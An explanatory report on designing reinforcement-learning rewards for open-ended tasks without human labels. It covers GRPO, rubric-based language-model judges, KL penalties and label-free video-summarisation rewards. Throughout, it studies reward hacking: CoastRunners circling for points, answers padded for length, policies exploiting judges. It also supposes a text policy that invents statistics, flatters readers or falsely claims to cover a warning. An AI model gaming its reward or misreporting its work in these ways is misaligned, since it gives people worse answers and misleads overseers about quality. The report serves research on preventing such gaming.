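# Designing rewards for open-ended tasks that resist gaming, without human labels

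## What a reward is and how it comes to be gamed

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system produces an output, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward outputs more probable. For a chess program, the reward can be the result of the game. For a large language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the reward is usually a single score for a finished answer. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because mathematically it is a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

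The result of training then depends on the score, and for many tasks nobody has a good one. An open-ended task, such as writing an essay, a research report or health advice, has many acceptable outputs and no answer key or program that settles which of them are good. People can grade such work, but they cannot grade every output produced in training. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one version of its reasoning model for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs each, or about 5.3 million outputs in total. Researchers are therefore looking for rewards that need no human grading. The main worry is that long training against a flawed score tends to teach the policy to exploit the flaws.

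### One round of training

Suppose a person writes that their neck hurts after hours of looking at a phone, and asks what to do. The policy writes four answers, which differ because it draws each token at random from its probabilities. A judge, a language model instructed to assess outputs, then checks each answer against a rubric. A rubric is a list of written criteria, often weighted and specific to one question. HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations that many experiments use, gives each criterion between −10 and +10 points, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). For the neck question, a rubric might award 9 points for naming the symptoms that call for a doctor, award 6 for practical advice on posture and breaks, and deduct 5 for recommending strong painkillers outright.

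Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, turn such judgements into a reward with the formula

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if it does not. An answer that meets both positive criteria and leaves out the painkillers scores 15/15, or 1. An answer that does nothing except recommend painkillers scores −5/15. (Some implementations cut negative totals off at zero.)

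A reward of 0.6 may be good for a hard question and poor for an easy one. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), therefore compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. Each answer $i$ gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

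For the four answers about the neck, the mean is 0.42 and the standard deviation 0.48.

| Answer | What the judge finds in it | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Warning signs and practical advice | 1.00 | +1.21 |
| B | Warning signs only | 0.60 | +0.38 |
| C | Practical advice only | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| D | Strong painkillers only | −0.33 | −1.55 |

The algorithm makes the tokens of A much more probable and those of B slightly more so, leaves those of C almost unchanged, and makes those of D less probable. It repeats this with other questions for hundreds or thousands of steps. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second model of about the policy's size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a lot of memory. DeepSeek sampled groups of 64 answers per question for *DeepSeekMath* and 16 for *DeepSeek-R1*, while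 *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) describes a run on HealthBench with only four.

Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If answer A opens with a paragraph of empty sympathy, the update reinforces that paragraph along with the list of warning signs, and only comparison over many questions can separate the two. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions whose answers nearly all score alike, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. If three answers score 0.60 and one scores 0.62, the last gets an advantage of 1.73, higher than that of the best answer in the table. The judge may have given the extra 0.02 for something as trivial as a bulleted list.

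GRPO also holds the policy back. Within a single update, a limit on the ratio between new and old probabilities removes the incentive for very large steps. Over the whole run, a penalty on KL divergence does similar work. KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the model it started as:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

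Here $x$ is the question, $y$ an answer, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference, usually the starting model. The algorithm multiplies the divergence by a coefficient and subtracts the result from its objective. Answers of a kind the starting model would almost never have written add a lot to the divergence, so the policy learns to write them only if the extra reward outweighs the added penalty.

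Designers choose how strongly the KL penalty keeps the model close to the reference. The coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, where DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. The four-answer HealthBench run had no KL penalty. The penalty does not measure quality, so it penalises a change for the better as much as an equally large change for the worse. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether it prevents overoptimisation, which is training past the point where a higher score still brings higher quality.

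### The score and the goal

The designers want advice that is correct, safe and useful to the person who asked, and this is the true objective. Training instead raises the proxy reward, a score that stands in for that quality. Writing the criteria down in a rubric does not remove the gap between the two. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is because the policy learns to pass the rubric as one particular judge applies it.

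OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a classic example, in which its researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the points would reflect the racing well enough. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, even though it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

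The case contains two faults that are easy to confuse. A specification error is a mismatch between the written or learned reward and what its designers wanted, whether or not the policy exploits it. This fault existed before training began, because the points for targets had changed the optimal policy from racing to going in circles (DeepMind, 2020). Reward hacking, or gaming the reward, means raising the proxy reward without doing the task better, and it began only once the agent had found the lagoon. Good behaviour in training is only weak evidence that a reward is right. Under the same reward, an agent unable to time its circles might have driven round the course, and its designers would have had no reason to doubt the score.

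A small experiment in robotics separates the two faults neatly. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh examined policies for simulated humanoid robots that were supposed to walk or crawl. Of 67 learned policies, 9 earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reference reward, and the raters judged the movement of all 9 unnatural. Perhaps reinforcement learning just tends to find odd solutions. To check, the researchers wrote two controllers by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned comparable rewards with no learning involved. The error therefore lay in the reward itself. (The raters were two of the researchers, but a robot that rocks in place and scores well at walking hardly needs a larger panel.)

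Designers keep using rewards that only approximate the goal because rewards that match it exactly are often hard to learn from. A robot that gets a point only for finishing its task may never finish by chance. Every attempt then scores zero, and the algorithm has no differences in score to learn from. Points for partial progress solve that problem, but they also make the reward measure something slightly different from finishing the task.

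### Answers that grow longer

In open-ended writing, a model usually games its reward by writing longer answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking, because longer answers tend to get higher ratings and length can pass for thoroughness. Suppose one answer about the neck gives sound advice in five sentences, and another gives the same advice followed by a page on the anatomy of the spine. If the judge scores the second slightly higher, GRPO makes answers like it more probable. The next group of answers is then longer on average, and the longest again has an advantage.

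In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), for example, models trained to imitate human conversation, with a small language model as judge, produced implausibly long monologues full of repetition and tangential worries. When the researchers added a term to the reward that depended on length, other hacks appeared. The same tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge, which the researchers could not afford to use in training. But strong judges can also favor long outputs. In *RLAR* (2026), models trained with GPT-5 as judge wrote outputs 30 percent longer than those of models whose rewards came partly from fixed rules.

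Answers sometimes grow longer because the extra length helps, not because the model is gaming the reward. When DeepSeek trained a model purely on whether its final answers were correct, its responses grew steadily longer and its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Length can also grow because of the training objective rather than the judge. *OR Else* (2026) cites work that found a bias towards longer responses in GRPO's own objective. This bias may arise because the original version of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so a long bad answer gets a weaker push down per token than a short bad one.

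In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), models trained with a reward model on chat prompts averaged 729 tokens in reply to open-ended instructions, compared with 668 before training, while their answers to mathematics problems stayed close to the original length. On a second set of open-ended prompts, a statistical correction for length and formatting lowered the win rates of the models trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points but did not change the models' ranking. Length and formatting therefore inflated the scores in that experiment but did not account for most of the gain.

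### Why an answer key is not enough

DeepSeek did not use learned judges for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 if they matched and 0 if they didn't. For programming, it ran the code against a set of tests. Padding and flattery don't raise the reward under these checks, but a test suite is still a proxy, because an incorrect program can pass if the tests are incomplete.

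However, the check needs something to match. DeepSeek excluded even mathematical proofs from its training data because their correctness was too hard to determine, and *DeepSeek-R1* says that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing. Two good answers about a sore neck may share hardly a sentence, and an answer may be entirely accurate but omit the one warning that mattered. A developer could turn the question into multiple choice, but then training would reward picking an option, which is a different skill from advising someone.

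For general conversation, DeepSeek fell back on reward models, which are trained to score outputs. It used the helpfulness reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that training on it for longer could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. This shows that a model can decline in some respect while its reward rises, but it does not prove that the answers became less helpful, since programming skill is only an indirect measure of helpfulness.

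### What "without human labels" means

Traditionally, people mark the better of two outputs, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. In this report, a human label is a person's judgement of a particular output or pair of outputs, collected to train or compute the reward. A method works without human labels if it uses no such judgement anywhere in the reward. A reward model trained on human comparisons therefore relies on human labels, even if nobody looks at an output once training has started.

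The definition excludes only human judgements that feed into the reward. People may still have written the text that the policy first learned from, filmed the videos, or drafted the rubric and the judge's instructions. They may also inspect the finished model, as long as their verdicts do not feed back into the reward. DeepSeek's helpfulness data meets this definition because no person ranked the answers. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the two answers in each pair four times, in random order. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner, taking care that winners and losers were of similar length overall. However, DeepSeek-V3 had itself learned from a great deal of human writing, and it is unclear how much human judgement entered the data that way.

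### Where the reward could come from instead

Researchers have proposed five main sources or safeguards for such a reward.

- A language model can act as judge, usually with a rubric, on the ground that assessing an answer is easier than writing one.
- The reward can come from the policy's own confidence, or from agreement among its samples, which leaves no outside judge to fool.
- Unlabelled text and video can supply the check, because a withheld passage or the true order of the frames is a fact that no one has to grade.
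- The reward can change during training, since a policy may outgrow any fixed one; *DeepSeekMath* already tried retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs.
- Developers can treat every proxy as flawed and limit how hard they optimise it, for instance with a KL penalty or by stopping early.

Many developers combine several of these methods. Advocates of the methods disagree about whether a stronger judge or a better rubric stops gaming or merely makes it harder to see. They also disagree about whether anyone can detect gaming without human labels, how much harm undetected gaming does, and how much the methods still depend on human judgement.

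## Choosing video frames: a label-free reward on a narrow task

In 2018, three researchers trained a policy without human labels to summarise a video by picking some of its frames, a much smaller task than writing an essay. The policy gives each frame a probability of selection, and a formula scores the frames it picks, so no person or language model judges the result. The score is a self-supervised reward, meaning that it comes from structure in unlabelled data.

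### From feature distances to entropy

Zhou, Qiao and Xiang (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Video Summarization with Diversity-Representativeness Reward*, observed that people disagree about which parts of a video matter, so no video has a single correct summary. They therefore rewarded summaries for two properties rather than for matching human choices. The selected frames should differ from one another (diversity), and every frame in the video should resemble at least one selected frame (representativeness).

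To compare frames, they ran each one through GoogLeNet, an existing image-recognition network, and kept the list of numbers it computes just before it names what is in the picture. These numbers are the frame's features. If $S$ is the set of $k$ selected frames, $N$ the number of frames in the video and $x_t$ the features of frame $t$, the two rewards are

$$R_{\mathrm{div}} = \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{t \in S} \sum_{\substack{t' \in S \\ t' \neq t}} d(x_t, x_{t'}), \qquad R_{\mathrm{rep}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \min_{t' \in S} \lVert x_t - x_{t'} \rVert\right)$$

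where $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity, so it is 0 for features that point in the same direction and 1 for features that have nothing in common. The total reward is the sum of the two. In each round of training the policy drew five random selections from the same video, and the algorithm made the choices in the better-scoring ones more probable.

Zhou and colleagues added a rule that any two frames more than 20 positions apart (ten seconds at their two frames per second) count as completely different, with a distance of 1, because similar-looking moments far apart may both matter to the story. The rule set about 50 to 70 percent of the distances to 1 early in training, and about 80 to 90 percent later. As they expected, the policy had learned to spread its picks out in time because distant frames receive more reward. This usually gives a reasonable summary, but the diversity term would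 also give full reward to ten identical shots of a newsreader if they were far enough apart.

Mishra, Ballester and Karatzas (2026), in *TRIMMER*, kept both goals but replaced distances between features with differences in entropy. They turn each frame's features into a probability distribution $D_t$ and compute its entropy:

$$H_t = -\sum_{j} D_t^j \log D_t^j$$

Entropy is low if a few features account for most of the total and high if many features contribute about equally. The first reward term uses the relative change in entropy from the previous frame, $\Delta_t = |H_t - H_{t-1}| / H_t$, and the second uses the distance in entropy from each frame to its nearest selected frame:

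$$R_{\mathrm{change}} = \frac{1}{|S|-1}\sum_{t \in S} \Delta_t, \qquad R_{\mathrm{rep}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\min_{t' \in S}|H_t - H_{t'}|\right)$$

The total is $R = R_{\mathrm{change}} + \lambda R_{\mathrm{rep}}$, with $\lambda = 0.85$. (The paper's main equation has this form, but some captions put the weight on the change term instead. The main equation fits better with the remark that representativeness tends to be the larger of the two and needs scaling down.)

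Mishra and colleagues argue that entropy captures patterns that cosine similarity misses. Using entropy also takes little compute, because the change term needs one number per selected frame rather than a comparison of every pair. Before reinforcement learning, they pretrain the network on a pretext task, whose answers come from the data itself. The network receives two copies of a video with different frames blanked out and learns to give the frames in both similar scores. Reinforcement learning then starts from a policy that can already identify, to some extent, which frames stand out.

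### Six frames and two summaries

Suppose a video has only six frames, with these entropies:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Relative change | – | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

If the policy selects frames 2, 3 and 6, their changes add up to 0.85, and dividing by 2 gives 0.42. Each of the three frames left out is within 0.1 of a selected one, so the mean distance over all six frames is 0.05 and representativeness is 0.95. The total reward is 0.42 + 0.85 × 0.95, or about 1.23.

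If the policy drops frame 2 and keeps only frames 3 and 6, the changes add up to 0.80, but the formula now divides by 1. Representativeness falls to 0.61 because frames 1, 2 and 5 are far from both selected frames. The total still rises to about 1.32. The highest-scoring summary consists of the video's last two frames, 5 and 6, with a score of 1.66.

The thin summary scores higher mainly because the formula divides by one less than the number of selected frames, which doubles the average change for two frames but raises it by only half for three. That divisor would make more sense if change were measured from one selected frame to the next, since three frames have two gaps between them. The fuller summary would then score higher, 1.08 to 0.77. It also scores higher, 1.31 to 1.29, if the weight of 0.85 goes on the change term. So even on a problem this small, details of the formula that look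 typographical decide which summary the policy learns to produce.

Something other than the reward therefore has to control how many frames the policy selects. TRIMMER adds a penalty on the squared difference between the average selection probability and 0.5. Zhou and colleagues had introduced the same kind of penalty to solve the opposite problem, since selecting more frames raised the reward under their formula. With TRIMMER's published weight of 0.01, the penalty is at most 0.0025, far too small to close the gap of 0.08 between the two summaries above. A separate rule determines the length of the finished summary. After training, a program cuts the video into segments, averages the frame scores within each one, and picks the segments with the highest total score that fit into 15 percent of the video's running time.

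The example also contains a specification error that no choice of weights would fix. Frames 1 and 5 both have an entropy of 2.0, so the formula treats frame 1 as perfectly represented when frame 5 is selected. But frame 1 might show a kitchen and frame 5 a street. Entropy reduces the 2,048 numbers that describe a frame to one, which measures how evenly the features are spread but not which features they are. The distances that Zhou and colleagues used would have distinguished the two frames.

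### How human ratings exposed a bad measure

People who have watched the videos can judge whether such errors matter in practice. Researchers mostly use two small collections of videos with human annotations. SumMe has 25 videos of one to six minutes, each annotated by 15 to 18 people. TVSum has 50 videos of two to ten minutes, and 20 people rated the importance of every part of each video. Neither the 2018 reward nor TRIMMER's uses these annotations, so they can serve as an outside check.

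For years the standard measure was F1, which combines the share of the machine's summary that appears in a person's summary with the share of the person's summary that appears in the machine's. The 2018 method scored 57.6 percent on TVSum, while the best earlier method trained on human annotations scored 56.3.

Then *Rethinking the Evaluation of Video Summaries* (2019), by Otani and colleagues, tested summaries built from random importance scores. Although the importance scores did not depend on the video's content, the summaries' F1 scores were about as good as those of the best methods. In some cases, the random summaries even scored higher than human summaries, each of which was compared with the summaries other people had made.

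The cause was the program that assembles the summary. Suppose it must fill 15 seconds with either one 15-second segment scored 0.9 or three 5-second segments scored 0.4 each. It picks the three short segments because their scores total 1.2, even though the long one contains better material. It tends to pick short segments whatever the scores are. For TVSum, researchers also converted the human ratings into summaries made of segments, so the machine and human summaries could overlap heavily even if the machine's scores and the human ratings disagreed about what was important, and F1 mostly reflected segment lengths.

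Otani and colleagues proposed comparing the importance scores directly, before any program turns them into a summary. A common statistic for this is Kendall's τ, which is the share of frame pairs that the two sets of scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 on average for random ones. *Reconstructive Sequence-Graph Network for Video Summarization* (2021) confirmed that random summaries do not correlate with human ratings on this kind of measure, while people's ratings do correlate with one another.

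The table gives the values that Mishra and colleagues report. CSTA and DMASum are supervised methods, meaning they learned from human ratings. SSPVS is another method that the comparison lists as self-supervised.

| Source of the importance scores | Learned from human ratings? | τ on TVSum | τ on SumMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Zhou and colleagues | No | 0.020 | 0.043 |
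| TRIMMER | No | 0.195 | 0.135 |
| SSPVS | No | 0.181 | 0.192 |
| DMASum | Yes | 0.203 | 0.063 |
| CSTA | Yes | 0.194 | 0.246 |
| A human annotator | – | 0.177 | 0.212 |

The 2018 method, which had appeared to beat supervised training, is barely better than chance. A variant called DR-DSN2000, apparently trained for longer, reached 0.152 on TVSum but fell slightly below zero on SumMe. TRIMMER does much better. On TVSum it matches CSTA and comes close to DMASum, but on SumMe CSTA's correlation is nearly twice TRIMMER's. The claim that TRIMMER leads all unsupervised and self-supervised methods holds only on TVSum, because SSPVS does better on SumMe.

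All these correlations are low. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.195 means that the policy and the human raters put about 60 percent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. TRIMMER's score on TVSum is higher than the human score, but this does not show that it summarises better than a person. Each annotator has individual tastes, so a model that predicts roughly what most people like can agree with the group better than its members do.

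It is also unclear how much the details of the entropy reward contribute. With only the change term, τ on TVSum was 0.186, and with only representativeness it was 0.190. TRIM, a predecessor without reinforcement learning, reached 0.181. These differences are small. Mishra and colleagues also chose $\lambda$ and other settings by their results on the same two collections, so human ratings indirectly influenced the method. Still, the results are good evidence that a crude formula can give a usable reward without labels. The formula does not recognize what a frame shows, yet its rankings on TVSum were about as close to human opinion as those of methods trained on the ratings.

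### Rewards from a video model's answers

Large video models can take in only a limited number of frames at once, so other researchers choose frames that let a model answer a question about a long video. They judge a set of frames by whether the model answers correctly after seeing it, which is a more definite measure than diversity.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ReFoCUS*, trained a policy to select up to 32 frames from as many as 512. A frozen video model, one whose parameters do not change during training, then scores the options of a multiple-choice question, and the reward is

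$$r = \frac{p(y^*) - p(\tilde{y})}{p(y^*) + p(\tilde{y})}$$

where $y^*$ is the correct answer and $\tilde{y}$ the wrong answer that the model rates highest. If one set of frames leads the model to give 0.6 to the correct answer and 0.2 to the best wrong one, the reward is 0.5. If another leaves them level at 0.4 each, the reward is 0. GRPO then compares several sets of frames for the same question. Many questions are useless for this, because the model answers them equally well whichever frames it sees and all the rewards come out alike. Lee and colleagues filtered these out, which reduced 962,000 questions to 393,000.

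The trained policy raised accuracy on Video-MME, a general test of video understanding, by 2.0 to 4.3 percentage points across 13 models, compared with taking 32 frames at regular intervals. The frames it chose also seem to contain the evidence for the answers, because accuracy fell much more when Lee and colleagues blurred the frames the policy selected most often than when they blurred random ones.

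Chang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Label Priors to Task Evidence*, use a similar reward in a method they call Bayesian GRPO. They first train a selector on labels that mark the relevant frames. They then reward it with the logarithm of the probability that a frozen model gives to the correct answer, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the first selector. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

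$$q^*(z) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{prior}}(z)\, \exp\left(\frac{R(z)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $z$ is a set of frames, $\pi_{\mathrm{prior}}$ is the first selector, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, which Chang and colleagues set to 0.2. If a set of frames raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.50 to 0.61, its reward rises by 0.2, and the optimal policy picks it about 2.7 times as often relative to the first selector.

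With eight frames and the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the first selector reached 58.5 percent on Video-MME and the full method reached 61.5. Training with a reward that only recorded whether the answer was right reached 57.3 percent, which is worse than no reinforcement learning. This is probably because that reward is the same for every set of frames that leads to a correct answer, whereas the probability distinguishes a confident correct answer from a lucky one.

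Chang and colleagues' comparisons vary the reward and the frozen model but not the KL penalty, so they do not establish the paper's claim that the penalty prevents reward hacking. They do show that a selector trained with one frozen model works almost exactly as well for a second model as a selector trained with the second model. A selector that had only learned to exploit the first model's quirks would probably not transfer so well.

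These two methods need more information than TRIMMER does. ReFoCUS needs a known correct answer for every training question, but no labels on frames. Bayesian GRPO uses both answer and frame labels. Chang and colleagues describe the frame labels as human annotations in their main text, but report in their appendix that GPT-4o, a language model, constructed the questions and scored the relevance of the frames. Bayesian GRPO may therefore need little or no human labelling, but it still depends on an answer key. Lee and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions because open-ended ones tend to give ambiguous rewards.

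The diversity and representativeness rewards from 2018 have also been added to a reward for matching known answers. *Video-R4* (Tang, Shimada and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to read text in videos by repeatedly selecting frames and zooming in on parts of them. It gave the two older rewards less weight than correct answers. Removing them lowered accuracy from 56.2 to 55.7 percent on one test and from 64.2 to 62.2 percent on another. A flaw in the diversity formula does limited damage in this setup, because a varied set of pictures that leads to a wrong answer still misses most of the reward.

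### What changes when the output is text

A video summary, like an essay, has many acceptable versions. It is easier to reward than an essay mainly because the policy controls little of what the formula measures.

The policy can only choose among existing frames. There are about $7 \times 10^{50}$ ways to pick 32 frames from 512, but every selection consists of real pictures from the right video. The worst summary the policy can produce is repetitive or misses the point, and anyone who watches it can see that. Lee and colleagues, for instance, worried that their policy might pick a dense run of early frames, so they added a term that rewards varied selections.

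A policy that writes text creates its own material, so it can answer the question about a sore neck with an invented statistic, flatter the reader, or claim to have covered a warning sign that it never mentions. The designers of its reward have to anticipate problems in text that nobody has written yet, which is harder than listing most of the ways a selection of frames might be bad.

The features of the frames are also fixed before training starts. The policy affects whether frame 3's entropy of 3.0 enters the formula in the example, but it cannot change that value. The same is true of ReFoCUS, where the frozen model processes frames that the policy did not make.

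Freezing the judge of an essay offers much less protection, because the policy writes everything the judge reads. Suppose a developer applied TRIMMER's change term to the paragraphs of an essay, using a frozen language model to compute their features. The policy could raise the entropy of one paragraph and lower that of the next, for example by alternating dense lists with single repeated phrases. It would then be writing the text to produce certain features, even though those features would still describe the text accurately.

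Length is just as easy to control for video. The program that assembles the summary stops at 15 percent of the running time, so the policy cannot gain anything by padding. A fixed limit works less well for text, where longer answers are the most common form of gaming, because the right length depends on the question. A limit long enough for a research report leaves room for padding in a reply about a sore neck. A tight limit would cut off answers that need the space, and a policy could still fill it with whatever the judge scores highest. Even for video, the fixed limit led the program to favor short segments, which made F1 misleading.

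The human ratings make the largest difference. Because every possible summary consists of frames from the same video, people need to rate the parts of that video only once, and researchers can then check any later policy against those ratings at no extra cost. This is how they discovered that the 2018 method was barely better than chance. The ratings were already there, and only the statistic had to change. (It still took several years for anyone to notice that random scores did equally well on F1.)

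Ratings of text can't be reused in this way. If 20 people grade 50 essays, their grades apply only to those essays, and the next policy will write different ones. A developer can pay people to read the new essays, which label-free rewards are supposed to avoid, or train a model to predict the grades. The predicted grades are another proxy, and they are least reliable for the kinds of essay that the raters never saw. A policy may learn to write those kinds of essay if they score well.

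## The case for a model as judge

A language model can read every new essay that a policy writes in training, which would be too many for people to read. Supporters of model judges argue that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a model can reward work that it could not reliably write itself. Unlike a reward model that returns only a number, a judge that works from written criteria also lets people read what is being rewarded, see which criterion an answer failed, and rewrite any criterion that turns out to be wrong.

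### Why checking can be easier than writing

A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls this a computational gap and describes similar gaps for facts and taste. The gap for facts is like the one between recalling a name and recognising it on a list. A model asked whether Paris is the capital of France only has to choose between yes and no, while a model asked to name the capital has to pick from its whole vocabulary. For taste, people can recognise great prose that they couldn't write, and language models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own even when they can't match it.

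Davidson and colleagues studied how the gap arises for facts by training eight open models on 150 invented ones, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. Models that had seen a fact too few times could neither recognise nor produce the answer, and the gap usually closed once they had seen it often enough. A judge is therefore most useful on material that the policy has only partly learned.

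Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, measured the gap in creative writing. They compare the average quality of a single attempt with the average quality of the attempt that the model itself picks out of $N$:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\left[Q(x, y_{i^*})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[Q(x, y)\right]$$

Here $Q$ is the quality of a response to prompt $x$, and $y_{i^*}$ is the response that the model ranks highest among its own $N$. Suppose a model writes four stories with qualities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, which average 0.5. If the model always ranks the best story highest, the gap is $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$. If it picks at random, the gap is zero on average.

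In the experiment, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters wrote several stories for each prompt, compared every pair, and submitted the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, judged the submitted stories against single attempts. The submitted stories won more than half the time, even when the model had only two to choose from. The margin grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model.

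Reinforcement learning can turn this ability to select into an ability to write. If the judge consistently rewards the best of several attempts, the model becomes more likely to produce attempts like it, and the next group is better on average. Motwani and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write stories, using a frozen copy of it as the judge and criteria that changed during training. The reward relied on no stronger model and no human judgement. Human raters preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 70.5 percent of comparisons.

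### Taste, long reports and outdated facts

The evidence that models can judge taste is weaker than it looks from these numbers, because the verdicts come from GPT-5.2, which is itself a language model. If the small model and GPT-5.2 both rate ornate prose highly, GPT-5.2 will favor the stories the small model picks, and a gap will appear even if those stories are no better. The human comparisons are more convincing because they do not depend on GPT-5.2. They show that the whole method worked, but because they compare the final model with the original one, they do not measure how often the judge was right.

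Long factual reports cause a different problem, because the judge may not know whether the claims are true. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built pairs of long answers, one that a model wrote using the relevant document and one that it wrote from memory. Judges had to pick the answer based on the document. Across encyclopedic, scientific and medical questions, GPT-4o averaged 54 percent and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 58, compared with 50 for guessing. On the medical questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 was right only 33 percent of the time, so it tended to prefer the answer written from memory. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may know more, but no model can check a claim about something it has never read.

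A judge can look things up instead. With search tools, GPT-4o rose to 63 percent, and a 7-billion-parameter judge that Hu and colleagues trained to use tools reached 91 percent. But they made its training pairs the same way as the test pairs, so it may have partly learned to recognise answers written from a document. On two established tests of judging, the trained judge averaged 78.5 percent, only slightly above the 78.1 percent of a competing judge without tools.

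Judges may also accept claims that used to be true. When Davidson and colleagues changed one of their invented facts and continued training on the new version, the models began to give the new answer. But when asked to check answers, they still accepted the old one as well as the new one. The training text included no statement that the old answer was now wrong, and real texts rarely include one either. If doctors abandoned a treatment last year, a judge might reward answers that recommend it as readily as answers that recommend its replacement.

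### Reward models trained on AI preferences

*Constitutional AI* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, was the first well-known method to replace human comparisons with a model's. The researchers wrote a short list of principles. A model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a principle and revised them, and the researchers trained it on the revisions. A model then read pairs of answers and picked the one that fitted a principle better. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model to recognise harmless answers, but they still used human comparisons to train it to recognise helpful ones.

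To turn comparisons into a score, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians had long used to rate competitors from the results of their matches. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of one answer winning depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

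Here $y_w$ is the answer that won the comparison, $y_l$ is the one that lost, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the loss $\mathcal{L}$ over all pairs. If the reward model scores the winner 2 and the loser 1, it gives the actual result a probability of 73 percent, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31, and the update raises the winner's score relative to the loser's.

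The loss does not depend on who made the comparisons. If the judging model picks the longer answer whenever it is unsure, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, just as it would from people with the same habit. Random mistakes do less damage because they largely cancel out over many pairs.

This approach is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the judging model can either label pairs of answers for a reward model or supply rewards directly during training. Running a reward model takes less compute than using the judge directly, because it only has to compute one number per answer. With a direct judge, however, developers can change the instructions without collecting new pairs.

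*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, made the policy its own judge. The model wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them. The researchers paired the best with the worst, trained the model on those pairs, and repeated the process with the new model in both roles. They hoped its judging would improve along with its writing, whereas a frozen reward model stays the same. The risk is that a model that has learned an error will both repeat it and reward it. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* has the policy grade its own answers against a rubric, which gives the judge an outside standard, but its experiments cover only HealthBench.

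### Judges that explain and compare

A judge can write a critique as well as a score. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes these generative reward models from older ones that output only a number. It seems natural to ask for the critique first, so that the judge reasons before it scores.

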